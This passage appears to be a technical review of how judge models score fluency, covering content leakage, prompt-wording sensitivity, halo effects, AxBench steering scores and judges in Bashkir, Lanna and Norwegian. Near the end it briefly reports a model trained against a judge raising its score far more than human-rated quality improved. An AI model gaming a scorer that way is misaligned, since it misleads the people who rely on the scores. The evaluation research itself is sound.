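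The judge's differences in fluency were larger than the human ones, though, especially where the texts also differed greatly in relevance. Its fluency gap between assistants and raw models was about twice the human gap, compared with one and a half times for the altered assistants. This pattern would appear if relevance affected the judge's fluency scores, but also if the judge were harsher than people on bad prose, since the raw models wrote the worst prose. The ratios are too uncertain to choose between these explanations because they rest on 60 human comparisons spread over three pairings.

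The instructions to the humans contained much the same exclusions as the judge's prompt, so the agreement between the humans and the judge supports the prompt as a whole. It doesn't show how the judge would have scored without the exclusions.

### How much rewording alone changes scores

Adding an exclusion instruction also changes the wording of the prompt, and judges are sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* measured this sensitivity with five judge models and 12 datasets. The researchers had a language model write four paraphrases of each existing grading prompt they used. People compared the versions and rated how similar the tasks they described were, giving an average score of 76 out of 100.

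Five runs of the same judge with a fixed prompt and almost no randomness had a kappa, or chance-corrected agreement, of 0.89. Agreement fell to 0.24 across the five wordings of the instructions. Ten freelancers who worked from the same reworded instructions had an agreement of 0.80. The size of the fall for judges depends on the task, and agreement averaged 0.40 in a breakdown by eight tasks, which didn't include summaries.

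Rewording the prompt also changed rankings. In the study, judges compared four models on several tasks. On SummEval, models changed places in 40% of the comparisons between prompts, and two of the four paraphrases produced a different winner from the original prompt. In one of the dialogue tests, the order never changed. The SummEval result is for summary quality, and the study has no separate figure for fluency, so it doesn't show how often rewording would change a fluency ranking.

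Some disagreement between scores from the study's five fluency prompts seems reasonable. A careful grader would score differently under them, even though they might look equivalent at a glance. Only two ask the judge to look for capitalisation errors, which matters on SummEval because its summaries are all in lower case. The prompt with a reference summary asks the judge to "compare" the fluency. None of the five includes an instruction to ignore content.

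No tested feature of the prompt reliably made different judge models agree with one another. The features included the role given to the judge, the layout of the criteria and the length of the instructions. An extra 100 words changed kappa by −0.044, which was indistinguishable from no effect. Length alone therefore doesn't make a thousand-word prompt more reliable, although these prompts varied in phrasing and didn't add rulings like those Anand and colleagues wrote.

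This sensitivity makes it easy to misjudge an exclusion instruction. Suppose a judge gives a set of true texts an average fluency score of 4.6 and matched false ones 3.4. After someone adds "ignore factual content" to the prompt, the averages are 4.2 and 3.3. The gap between them, which measures leakage, has shrunk by a quarter, from 1.2 to 0.9, although the fall in both scores might look like a failure. Another harmless rewording might have reduced the gap just as much, so a fair test needs several wordings with the instruction and several without it.

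Averaging scores over several wordings of the prompt tends to cancel differences in how strict they make the judge, but it doesn't remove the leakage they share. If five prompts have leakages of 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4, the average score has a leakage of 0.3, about the same as a typical single score, but with less noise.

Some of the study's apparent benefit from using the majority score instead of the average came from leaving out difficult cases. On one dataset, scores correlated with human ratings at 0.54 when the researchers averaged the five prompts, and at 0.63 when they used the score that more than half the prompts agreed on, which left out cases without a majority. When they used the average for those cases, the correlation was 0.61 on that dataset, but slightly below that of plain averaging on the other two. The human ratings weren't ratings of fluency.

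### Reasons to include the instructions anyway

Exclusion instructions are inexpensive. The short version adds nine words. The long prompt can be longer than the texts it accompanies, and the judge has to process it for every comparison, but that is still far cheaper than training a new judge or hiring raters. An instruction may therefore be worth including even if it reduces leakage unreliably.

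The stronger argument for the instruction is that it defines what the score is supposed to mean. Researchers have used "fluency" for so many qualities that a score is hard to interpret without a definition. With the long prompt, anyone can see that stray markup should lower the score, but a casual tone or a false claim should not. A reader who thinks fluency should include register can change one rule.

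The instruction also makes individual scores easier to check. If the prompt tells the judge to ignore false claims, lowering a fluency score because of one is a mistake, whereas a judge without that instruction may have used a broader definition of fluency. Because Anand and colleagues' judge writes a short assessment of each text before scoring it, a person can search those assessments for remarks about accuracy or relevance. Finding no such remarks is weaker evidence that the judge ignored content, since it may lower a score for a false claim and then attribute the lower score to awkward phrasing.

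The main danger is that people will take the instruction as proof that the score excludes content. The statement "we instructed the judge to ignore factual accuracy" in a methods section only describes what the researchers asked for, and GPT-3.5's grammaticality scores show how far a judge's scores can depart from such an instruction.

Overly broad exclusions are a smaller risk. A judge told to ignore content might also ignore a wrong preposition or needless repetition, on the grounds that these affect the meaning. The long prompt guards against this by listing faults that should lower the score, such as missing words and repetition that disrupts reading. In the extreme case, a judge that gave every text a 5 would obey every exclusion and have no leakage, but its scores would be useless.

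## Do separate calls and a hidden source keep the scores apart?

Researchers who can't rely on an instruction can change the grading procedure instead. They can ask for each score in a separate call, which roughly halved one measure of the halo effect in a test on essays. They can also hide the source from the fluency judge so that it can't be used to check the text. This works less well for claims the judge can check from memory, and fluency judges without the source still gave slightly lower scores to sentences built from false data. Comparing texts that make the same claims is the safest option, but it often isn't possible.

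### One call per criterion

When a judge returns several scores in one reply, it predicts each score from text that includes the earlier ones, so a high score for grammar can raise the later score for argument. Making a separate call for each criterion keeps the other scores out of the judge's input.

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay audit from August 2026, covers 12 judge models and 2,377 essays, of which 977 are Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam and 1,400 are English student essays. The judges scored the Portuguese essays on the exam's five official criteria, each from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. In the main part of the audit, they returned all five scores in one short reply, without reasoning.

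Because a good essay tends to be good in several ways, the researcher calculated residual halo instead of a plain correlation between the scores:

1. Fit a model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion.
2. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one and standardise the result, which is called the residual.
3. For each judge, correlate the residuals for every pair of criteria and average the ten correlations.

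The model in the first step is a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for studying human examiners. It gives the odds of one score against the score just below it:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

Here θ is the essay's quality, α the judge's severity, δ the criterion's difficulty, ρ an adjustment for repeated runs, and τₖ the difficulty of reaching step k on the scale.

Suppose the model predicts 120 for both grammar and argument in one essay, and 80 for both in another. A judge gives the first essay 160 on both criteria and the second 40 on both. Its residuals are then +40 on both criteria for the first essay and −40 on both for the second. If this pattern holds across many essays, the judge has a high residual halo.

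The researcher tested separate calls by having only the six cheapest judges score 125 of the Portuguese essays one criterion at a time. Residual halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The test was exploratory because the researcher added it after registering the study's plan.

Some of the fall in correlation may be due to noise. The judges ran with a setting that adds randomness to their replies, and separate calls give each score its own random error. Independent errors weaken correlations even if the judge's general impression of the essay is as strong as before. The test used 3,750 calls, one per judge, essay and criterion, so there were no repeated scores to average.

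Residual halo also misses any impression that all the judges share. If every judge gave an essay lower scores on all five criteria because of one false claim, the model would estimate a lower quality θ for that essay, and the residuals would hardly change. Low residual halo therefore doesn't rule out that an essay's content is affecting its scores for form.

Separate calls stop one score from influencing the next, but they don't change a judge's default standard for good writing. Hu and colleagues found severe leakage even though each of their prompts contained only one criterion.

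Most projects can afford the extra calls. The audit's 110,571 calls cost about $460 in total, or 0.4 cents each. At that average price, scoring all 977 Portuguese essays once would cost about $4 with one call per essay and $20 with five.

### Do judges show more halo than trained people?

The audit's first answer to this question was a narrow yes. The judges' residual halo averaged 0.264, against 0.148 for trained human raters. The difference of 0.116 just exceeded the 0.10 margin the researcher had set in advance. But the judges' figure came from the Portuguese essays, while the human figure came from two sets of English essays with different criteria.

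The result reversed when the researcher then had the judges score the same English essays on the same criteria as the human raters and fitted one model to all the scores for each set.

| English essays | Residual halo of the judges | Residual halo of the two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In both sets, no judge showed more halo than the human rater who showed the most. The human halo values also differed greatly from those in the model that contained only human scores, where the same ratings gave values between 0.00 and 0.26.

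The researcher considers the question unresolved, partly because the second comparison was an unplanned check made after the first result was known. The audit gives no good reason to think that judges are worse than trained raters in this respect. It shows that residual halo figures from different studies, or from differently fitted models, aren't comparable. The fall from 0.31 to 0.16 is easier to interpret because both figures come from the same judges, essays and criteria.

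### Hiding the source

Separate calls also let researchers decide what the judge sees for each criterion, so they can keep the source from the fluency judge.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, a study of how models put data into words. The data were triples, short records such as "Slovakia | number of ministries | 15", based on local knowledge about the Czech Republic and Slovakia. The researchers made counterfactual versions by replacing entities with others of the same type, such as one place with another. Nine models then turned the triples into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a small Slavic language spoken in Germany.

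The fluency judge didn't see the triples. It received the sentence, the name of the language and a list of names and terms from the data, so that it wouldn't treat an unfamiliar Czech name as a mistake. The prompt also contained an exclusion instruction, with the example that a well-formed Czech sentence calling Prague the highest mountain in Slovakia must get a 5.

Counterfactual data still led to lower fluency scores. The table gives the average difference on a scale from 1 to 5, for 912 items that existed in both versions.

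| Judge | Fluency: counterfactual minus factual | Faithfulness: counterfactual minus factual |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −0.071 | −0.049 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | −0.198 | −0.177 |

These differences are small, at about 2% and 5% of the possible range for fluency. They are also far smaller than the 2.80 points GPT-3.5 deducted for reversed facts, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to the hidden source. Hu and colleagues used older judges and texts that contradicted a source the judge could see. Kochelka and colleagues used newer judges, sentences that mostly matched their data, and an explicit instruction to ignore truth.

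Both judges scored the same sentences, so awkward wording alone could explain why both preferred the factual versions. It couldn't explain why the score gap between factual and false versions was almost three times as large for DeepSeek as for Kimi. DeepSeek wasn't generally harsher, since its fluency scores averaged 3.74 over all the outputs and Kimi's averaged 3.69. DeepSeek either reacted more strongly to the false content or was more sensitive to any awkward wording the false data had caused.

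### What the judge already knows

A fluency judge can detect an error about a well-known fact without seeing the source. One of the counterfactual records dated the Battle of White Mountain, fought near Prague in 1620, to 2013. A judge that has learned the real date can recognize the error from the sentence alone. The same is true of a claim that the Danube flows into the Baltic Sea.

Hiding the source works better for facts that only the source contains. If a summary of a private meeting gives the deadline as Tuesday instead of Thursday, a judge without the transcript cannot detect the error.

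Because Kochelka and colleagues chose fairly obscure local facts, their averages may understate the penalty for a falsehood the judge recognises. In a separate task on 540 outputs, they asked the judges to label each sentence as factual, fictional or counterfactual. DeepSeek labelled only 47% of the counterfactual sentences correctly and called 8% of the factual ones counterfactual. Suppose DeepSeek lowered its fluency score only when it believed a sentence was counterfactual, and this caused the whole difference of 0.198. The penalty for each such sentence would then be 0.198 / (0.47 − 0.08), or about half a point. This estimate is rough, partly because DeepSeek could see the triples during the labelling task.

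The counterfactual sentences may also have been less fluent, because swapping entities produces combinations that are hard to express naturally. In one example from the study, the country's northernmost national park is called "the main railway station building in Prague". The sentence is grammatical, but no skilled writer would be comfortable with it, and a model has few similar examples to draw on. Kochelka and colleagues conclude that they can't cleanly separate bias in the judge from the difficulty of expressing unusual data.

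Human fluency scores for the same sentences could help show how much of the 0.071 difference came from the judge and how much from the sentences, because people should mark down awkward sentences too. The researchers compared Kimi's scores with human scores for faithfulness on 648 outputs. Kimi's average was 0.35 higher than the human average for factual data but only 0.16 higher for counterfactual data. Relative to the human scores, Kimi therefore favoured the factual versions by 0.19, several times its overall faithfulness difference of 0.049.

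### Comparing texts that say the same thing

If both texts in a pair make the same claims, the judge can't prefer one for its content, even if the claims are false. For example, two sentences that both say the Danube flows into the Baltic should lose about as many points for the error, leaving only a difference in wording.

This is easiest when every system works from the same detailed input, as in translation, paraphrasing or turning data into text. It also works for comparing a text before and after copy-editing. Even then, the match may be imperfect, as it was for the German refund sentences that Lim and colleagues compared.

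Kochelka and colleagues' results include two models that reproduced the same data almost perfectly. Kimi K3 gave Qwen3.5 122B an average of 4.90 for faithfulness and 4.15 for fluency, while Gemma 4 31B got 4.94 and 3.76. Gemma was slightly more faithful, so leakage from faithfulness into fluency would have helped Gemma and can't explain Qwen's 0.39 lead on fluency.

When the outputs differ more, researchers could keep only the items on which both systems were fully faithful. In the same study, 70% of all outputs got full marks for faithfulness from both judges, so plenty of data would remain. But the filter can make weak systems look more fluent than they are, because it removes their worst outputs. The smallest models, for example, averaged only 1.43 for faithfulness in Upper Sorbian, mostly because they failed to write proper sentences in it, and the filter would discard most of those outputs.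 The filter also depends on a faithfulness judge, whose scores may themselves be affected by wording.

Another option is to rewrite one text so that its claims match the other's, but the fluency score then partly measures the rewriter's prose. Rewriting a text to change its style can also change its content. Ji and colleagues had people check restyled research ideas, and about 7% of those checked had changed in substance.

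Matching content is impossible when the system is meant to change the content. An open question such as "What should I do in Vienna?" has many good answers that share no claims. A steered model that keeps mentioning Winston Churchill will also say different things from the original model, and forcing it to say the same things would undo the steering. Researchers who study steering therefore have to score content and form separately, then decide how to use the scores.

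### Three scores in AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) set a pattern that many later steering studies follow. For each of 500 concepts, it steered a model towards the concept while the model answered ten ordinary instructions. A judge then scored every answer from 0 to 2 on three criteria, with a separate prompt for each criterion.

| Score | What the judge sees besides the answer | What the prompt excludes |
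|---|---|---|
| Concept | the concept | grammar and logical coherence |
| Instruction | the user's instruction | grammar, coherence and informativeness |
| Fluency | nothing | completeness, relevance, informativeness and coherence with any wider context |

The fluency prompt doesn't explicitly exclude truth, so a judge could lower the score for a false claim and still follow the prompt.

Wu and colleagues first tried a single prompt for the whole evaluation, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. They added the fluency score because a steering method could otherwise score well by producing incoherent fragments that mentioned both the concept and the instruction. They describe these as findings from preliminary experiments and give no figures.

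One printed example suggests that the separate prompts can work. A model steered towards "enjoyable experiences" was asked to explain natural selection. It began, "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and went on to praise the participants' enthusiasm. The judge gave the answer 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, so the absurd content didn't lower its fluency score.

Wu and colleagues combine the three scores with the harmonic mean:

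H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

where c, i and f are the concept, instruction and fluency scores. For scores of 2, 2 and 1, this is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any score is 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the result is set to 0, which is also the value it approaches as a score shrinks towards 0.

| Concept, instruction, fluency | Harmonic mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
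| 2, 2, 1 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0.00 | 1.33 |

The harmonic mean is stricter because a good score on one criterion can't make up for a zero on another. This suits steering, since nobody wants gibberish about the right topic. (Macocco and colleagues call AxBench's formula a geometric average, but that would give 1.59 for the middle row.)

If leakage lowers the fluency score of an otherwise perfect answer from 2 to 1, the combined score falls by 0.5, but a drop in fluency from 1 to 0 lowers it by 1.5.

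The result also depends on whether the harmonic mean is taken before or after averaging across answers. Suppose half of a method's answers score 2, 2 and 0, because they are on topic but garbled, and the other half score 0, 2 and 2, because they are well written but lack the concept. Every answer has a harmonic mean of 0, so the method's average is 0. Averaging each criterion first gives 1, 2 and 1, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. The score of 0 describes the method better, because none of its answers were usable.

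### How well the AxBench scores match human ratings

Two later studies compared human ratings with those of judges using AxBench's criteria, and they give different impressions of the fluency score. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, 23 people rated 296 answers from four steering methods and an unsteered model. They rated fluency first, seeing only the answer. The next screen showed the instruction and the one after that showed the concept, and the raters couldn't go back to change a score. This kept the instruction and concept from influencing their fluency ratings, much as separate calls do for a judge.

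The judge and the raters ranked the five systems in the same order on the combined score. For individual answers, the rank correlation between the judge and the raters was 0.548 for both concept and instruction, but only 0.194 for fluency.

The researchers attribute the low correlation to a stricter judge and a lack of variation in the human scores. People gave 77% of the answers the top fluency score, while the judge gave 59% of them a 1. The lack of variation is the more convincing explanation, because a judge that was stricter by the same amount on every text would still rank the texts correctly. Most answers also had only one human rater, which adds noise. Still, a correlation of 0.194 is weak support for any single answer's fluency score, and the judge and the human raters could have ranked the systems in the same order largely because of the concept and instruction scores.

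Macocco and colleagues found better agreement between their own scores and those of a judge using criteria adapted from AxBench. They scored 1,200 outputs without knowing which method had produced each one. Kappa was 0.779 for the concept, 0.620 for fluency and 0.456 for following the instruction. On fluency, they and the judge gave the same score in about 85% of cases.

The choice of texts probably explains much of the difference. Macocco and colleagues sampled from every combination of model and method, including those that badly damaged the prose. The other study used each method at its best setting, so most of its answers were readable. The results suggest that these judges can tell broken prose from good prose but are poor at ranking texts that are all fairly fluent. Neither study tested whether strange content lowered the judge's fluency scores.

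### Pass marks

A pass mark is an alternative to averaging. For two sets of tests, on personality traits and emotions, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports the strongest effect each method achieved while fluency and relevance to the task both stayed above 85 out of 100. Extra fluency beyond that mark doesn't improve a method's result, and a strong effect is excluded if either score is too low.

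This makes the result very sensitive to leakage near the cutoff and insensitive to it elsewhere. Suppose a method's strongest setting scores 90 for the effect, 95 for relevance and 86 for fluency. If leakage lowers fluency by two points, the setting fails, and the reported effect drops to the method's score at a weaker setting, perhaps 70. The harmonic mean of the three scores would fall only from 90.2 to 89.4.

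A strict judge can cause the same problem. In the human study, the judge's fluency scores were 0.33 lower than people's on a scale from 0 to 2, about a sixth of the range. If the judge were stricter by the same proportion on the scale from 0 to 100, a text that people would score 95 would get less than 80 and fail. The researchers also tried other pass marks, and their method kept its lead.

Another weakness of the tests with the pass mark is that the judge gives all three scores in one reply. The prompt includes an instruction not to blend them, but the essay audit suggests that separate calls would be safer. The same researchers used separate calls for their AxBench tests.

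### Reporting the scores side by side

Combined results do not always show why a method failed. The same study followed steered conversations over 20 turns and counted the replies that scored at least 1 for both concept and fluency. The table gives the percentages near the start and end.

| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
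| Instruction in the prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| Adding a simple steering vector | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |

Contrastive covariance steering, the method the study introduces, has a higher combined result in the last column than an ordinary instruction. The other columns show that the instruction gradually lost its effect but never damaged the prose, while steering kept its effect but made more of the replies unreadable. A company writing to customers might well still prefer the instruction.

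*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 measures separately for 23 methods. The rows below come from the paper's tests on a small model, Gemma 2 2B, with English instructions. Each figure is the change from the unsteered model on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
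| A-PSR (learned steering at every layer) | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| S-PSR (the same at one layer) | 0.784 | 0.592 | 0.377 |
| DiffMean (a simple steering vector) | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompt did, but its output was less relevant and very slightly less fluent. DiffMean lost less fluency in total than S-PSR, but its trade-off was poor because it lost almost as much fluency as it gained in concept expression. A single score would not show these differences.

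Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. Yang and colleagues averaged 11 kinds of damage, including losses in fluency, knowledge and safety. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompt without also doing more damage, on either of the two models they tested. Their damage average also involves a choice of weights, since it counts a loss of fluency the same as a loss of mathematical ability.

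Some of the measured fluency loss may come from strange content affecting the fluency score. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because Macocco and colleagues found repetition in heavily steered outputs, and repetition is a real fault of form.

Yang and colleagues use AxBench's harmonic mean to choose one strength for each method in some of their tests, but they leave it out of their 15 measures. This is reasonable, since they need a single number to choose a setting but not to compare methods. Leakage can still affect the choice. If a judge treats strange content as disfluent, it will give strong steering too low a combined score, and the researchers may pick a weaker setting than they would with accurate fluency scores.

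## Can form be graded without a general judge model, and in languages it knows poorly?

A judge model that attends mainly to meaning can understand a text in a small language and still miss its errors of form, because a wrong case ending or a phrase translated word for word from English rarely obscures the meaning. Native speakers notice such errors at once, but their time is expensive, and speakers of some languages are hard to recruit.

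Researchers have therefore looked for ways to grade fluency without a general judge. The best-documented method is a scorer trained only to grade Norwegian fluency. It agreed with native speakers about as often as individual speakers agreed with the majority of their group. Simpler statistics take less compute, but most either change with a text's meaning or don't capture much of what makes it fluent.

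### Judges in Bashkir and northern Thai

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026) compared judge models with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Six language models wrote Bashkir texts, which three judge models and three native speakers scored from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence and "language", meaning how correct the Bashkir was overall.

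On 100 texts, the judges' rank correlation with the native speakers was 0.462 for grammar, 0.334 for coherence and 0.162 for language. The language correlation was not statistically significant, and with so few texts, its true value could plausibly lie between about −0.03 and 0.35. The judges' language scores may partly reflect whether the Bashkir is correct, but too weakly to be used for grading.

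The table gives the average language scores. The judges' averages cover a few more texts than the native speakers' do.

| Model that wrote the texts | Judges | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 2.56 | 3.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.58 | 3.24 |
| Phi-3-mini | 2.36 | 3.04 |
| DistilGPT2 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.16 | 1.70 |

The judges gave their highest score to GPT-2 base, which the native speakers ranked second to last. Both groups ranked GPT-2 medium last. Nearly three-quarters of that model's output was in other languages, mostly English, which even a judge that knows Bashkir poorly can presumably recognize.

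The better result for grammar may also overstate the judges' ability. Both groups gave the three larger models higher grammar scores than the three small GPT-2 models, which alone would produce a positive correlation. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the judges could rank two texts by the same model.

Arabov and Khaybullina also had the judges choose between pairs of texts. Mistral won 53% of its comparisons and YandexGPT 44%, which they report as a reversal of the top two models' order under direct scoring. But direct scoring had put YandexGPT ahead only on grammar, by 2.89 to 2.83, and Mistral slightly ahead on the other two criteria. Neither model lost a comparison, so any comparison between the two must have ended in a tie, and Mistral's higher win rate came from beating the weaker models more often. The judges had no clear preference between the two, although the native speakers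 clearly preferred YandexGPT on all three criteria.

All three judges were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models. But a larger model can have the same weakness, even in a language it writes well. *Assessing Thai Dialect Performance in LLMs with Automatic Benchmarks and Human Evaluation* (Limkonchotiwat, Masuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that native speakers of Lanna, a northern Thai dialect, gave the Lanna written by Google's Gemini 2 a score of 94 out of 100 for fluency. When Gemini 2 acted as a judge of Lanna, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.536 with theirs. That figure is preliminary, but it was low enough for the researchers to leave judge models out of their evaluation.

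### Wider evidence on judges and languages

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 47 language varieties, using pairs of responses that native speakers had rated for fluency, tone, local tone and local facts. A judge was right about a pair if its two scores implied the same winner, or the same tie, as the human ratings. GPT-4.1 was right in 42% of pairs when it scored each response alone and in 59% when it scored both side by side. All eight judges in the comparison did better when scoring side by side.

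These figures combine all four qualities. The fluency rubric also covers logical structure and conciseness, and its description of the top grade includes effective use of bullet points. A judge could match human ratings on this rubric without separating form from content.

The 47 varieties all belong to widely used languages, so the study provides little evidence about languages like Bashkir. Even among these varieties, a judge that Whitehouse and colleagues trained was right in 82% of pairs in Turkish but 38% in Bangladeshi Bengali. Accuracy did not simply follow the amount of data available in each language.

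Few researchers have studied judges in small languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings …* (2026) reports a search of titles and abstracts in a large archive of language-technology papers, as it stood in November 2025. The search found 650 papers that mentioned both language models and judging. Only 49 of them also contained a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource", and 33 of those used a model as a judge. The search would have missed papers that name a language without using such a term, so 33 is probably an undercount.

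Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human ratings or other trusted labels in at least one language, two checked only its consistency, and eight reported no check. Results in one language may not hold in another. One team built a judge for dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English.

### Do weak judges fall back on content?

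A judge that can't assess a text's form has to base its fluency score on something else, plausibly content. According to the survey, judges probably make more errors and show more bias in languages they know less well, for example by rewarding long answers or trusting their own knowledge over a reference. But none of these studies varied content while keeping form fixed, so they don't show that weak judges base fluency scores on content.

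The correlation in Bashkir may also be low because the judges scored almost at random, stayed near the middle of the scale, or favoured text that resembled Russian. Their average scores give the content explanation little support, because GPT-2 base came first for language but only fourth for coherence, the closest of the three criteria to content.

A weak judge's scores could also largely follow content because it detects few errors of form, even if it penalises a false claim no more than a strong judge does. Leakage accounts for a larger share of the variation in scores when the judge detects little of the difference in fluency between texts, just as it does when the texts barely differ in fluency.

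### Native speakers of Norwegian

Samuel and colleagues at first avoided the problem by relying on people. They tested the two Norwegian models described earlier, one trained on its own answers and one on machine-translated answers, along with Mistral Nemo, a multilingual model. Mistral Nemo had also been the judge that scored the first model's answers during training.

The researchers chose 100 prompts that called for long answers and had each model answer every prompt once. Pairing the answers gave 300 comparisons. Five master's students, all native speakers, judged all 300, marking one answer as more fluent or the two as equal.

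The guidelines told the students to disregard accuracy, completeness, creativity and length. They also listed the errors that count against fluency:

- **Grammar and spelling.** Examples include wrong agreement and splitting a compound, as in "kaffe kopp" for "kaffekopp" (coffee cup).
- **Translated English.** The phrase "gjøre en forskjell" copies "make a difference" word for word. A grammar checker might accept it, but a Norwegian reader would notice it.
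- **The wrong language.** An answer partly or wholly in English loses to a Norwegian one, whatever its quality.
- **Abrupt transitions.** The guidelines count disconnected ideas within a sentence as a fault of flow, which brings in a little content.

The students could see the prompt, so they could tell whether an answer was relevant. They also had to pick the more fluent answer even when the difference was small, whereas Anand and colleagues' long prompt treated such cases as ties. Before starting, each student practised on 10 examples and discussed disagreements with the others.

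The table shows how often the model in each row beat the model in each column. The majority decided each comparison, and a tie counted as half a win.

| Model | Against the model trained on its own answers | Against the model trained on translations | Against Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on its own answers | – | 67.5% | 91.8% |
| Trained on translations | 32.5% | – | 87.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 8.2% | 12.5% | – |

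About a third of the comparisons between the top two models were ties, so the 67.5% corresponds to roughly 51 wins, 33 ties and 16 losses per 100 comparisons. Translated training data made the prose less natural, but often not enough for readers to notice in a given answer.

Mistral Nemo's poor result is surprising, because the winning model was trained using its scores. Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight different judges and found almost no correlation (0.067) between a judge's fluency in Norwegian and the fluency of the model trained with it. However, all the trained models were about equally fluent, so a strong correlation was unlikely.

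The judges scored correctness, safety, conciseness and other aspects of overall quality, so the result doesn't show that a disfluent judge can grade fluency. The trained model most likely stayed fluent because it learned only from Norwegian text it had generated itself, as Samuel and colleagues suggest.

The guidelines seem sensible, but nobody tested whether the students managed to ignore accuracy. Each student also needed 15 to 20 hours, and at 236 kroner an hour the five together cost roughly 18,000 to 24,000 kroner. Samuel and colleagues wanted to compare many more versions of their models, so they trained a scorer to replace the students.

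### A scorer trained on pairs of sentences

The scorer is a Norwegian language model, NorMistral 11B, with an added output that gives a single number for a text. It learned from pairs in which one text was more fluent than the other. The pairs came from two sources:

1. **Corrected essays.** People learning Norwegian had written sentences with mistakes, and the corrected version of each sentence was the better text. These pairs teach grammar.
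2. **Back-translation.** One program translated a well-written Norwegian sentence into English, and another translated it back. The original was the better text. These pairs teach the scorer to recognise translated prose and poor word choice.

If r(x) is the scorer's number for text x, x₁ the better text and x₂ the worse one, training minimises the average of

L = −log σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂))

where σ is the function in Arena's ranking formula that turns a difference into a probability.

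The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scorer gives the better text a 2 and the worse text a 1, σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it swaps the scores, σ(−1) = 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31.

Training on pairs of texts with nearly the same content pushes the scorer towards form. Suppose it gives text x the score r(x) = aF(x) + bC(x), where F is the quality of the form and C that of the content. If both texts have the same content, the bC terms cancel and the difference between their scores is a(F(x₁) − F(x₂)). The scorer can then reduce its loss only by getting better at recognising form.

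But if b cancels, training doesn't push it towards zero either. NorMistral learned in pretraining which statements are likely, and it may use that to tell an original sentence from a stilted translation. The scorer could then mark down "Baltic Sea" as well, even though it never saw a pair that differed in truth. One way to discourage this would be to add pairs in which the better-written sentence is false and the clumsy one is true, since a scorer that favoured truth would have a higher loss on them.

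The existing pairs also still differ somewhat in content. For example, a translation program may turn the Norwegian "mormor" (mother's mother) into the English "grandmother" and then back into the Norwegian "bestemor", which could mean either grandmother. Such losses always occur in the worse text, so the scorer could learn to reward precise content. Translation errors could similarly teach it to penalise strange claims.

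The back-translation pairs also contrast human writing with machine output, so the scorer may have learned to recognise signs of machine translation that don't bother readers.

### How good is 85.5%?

Samuel and colleagues tested the scorer on the comparisons in which the students had agreed on a winner. It chose the same winner in 85.5% of them, and individual students matched the consensus in 83.2% when their ties are excluded.

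This is a good result for a scorer that never saw the students' verdicts during training. The comparison somewhat favors the students, because each student's own vote helped form the consensus.

However, always choosing the answer from the model that won more often overall, without looking at the texts, would have done about as well. Using the win rates above, and assuming that only the top two models ever tied, this rule would be right in about 230 of 267 decided comparisons, or 86%. If there were other ties, the figure would be higher. The 85.5% therefore shows that the scorer can tell the three models apart, but not that it can rank two answers from the same model.

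The scorer may also have an advantage in telling the three models apart. Like the scorer, two of them were built from NorMistral, while Mistral Nemo was not. A scorer that favored text from its own family would rank Mistral Nemo last even if it measured fluency poorly. That bias couldn't separate the top two models, since both come from NorMistral. The scorer rated those two 92.2 and 85.7 out of 100, in the same order as the students, and gave Mistral Nemo 65.3.

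A low score can also have a cause other than bad prose. Early in one training run, a model scored only 87.5. When the researchers read the answers, they found that some were in English and the Norwegian ones were fine. Reading a sample is the easiest way to catch this.

Using such a scorer as a training target is risky because a model can learn to raise its score more than it improves the text for readers. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a model with one of their judges, then had people and another judge rate the improvement in 10 languages. The gain on the 5-point scale was 0.86 points by the judge's ratings but 0.36 by people's. The researchers suspect that judges give high scores to a caricature of native writing. It is safer to use a scorer only to measure models, as Samuel and colleagues did with their fluency scorer.

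### Perplexity and SLOR

The simplest alternative needs no fluency training at all. A language model assigns a probability p(S) to a sentence S of n words, and its perplexity is

perplexity = exp(−ln p(S) / n)

Clumsy grammar usually makes a sentence less predictable and so raises its perplexity, but rare words and false claims do the same. Repetition can make writing worse yet lower its perplexity, because repeated text is easy to predict.

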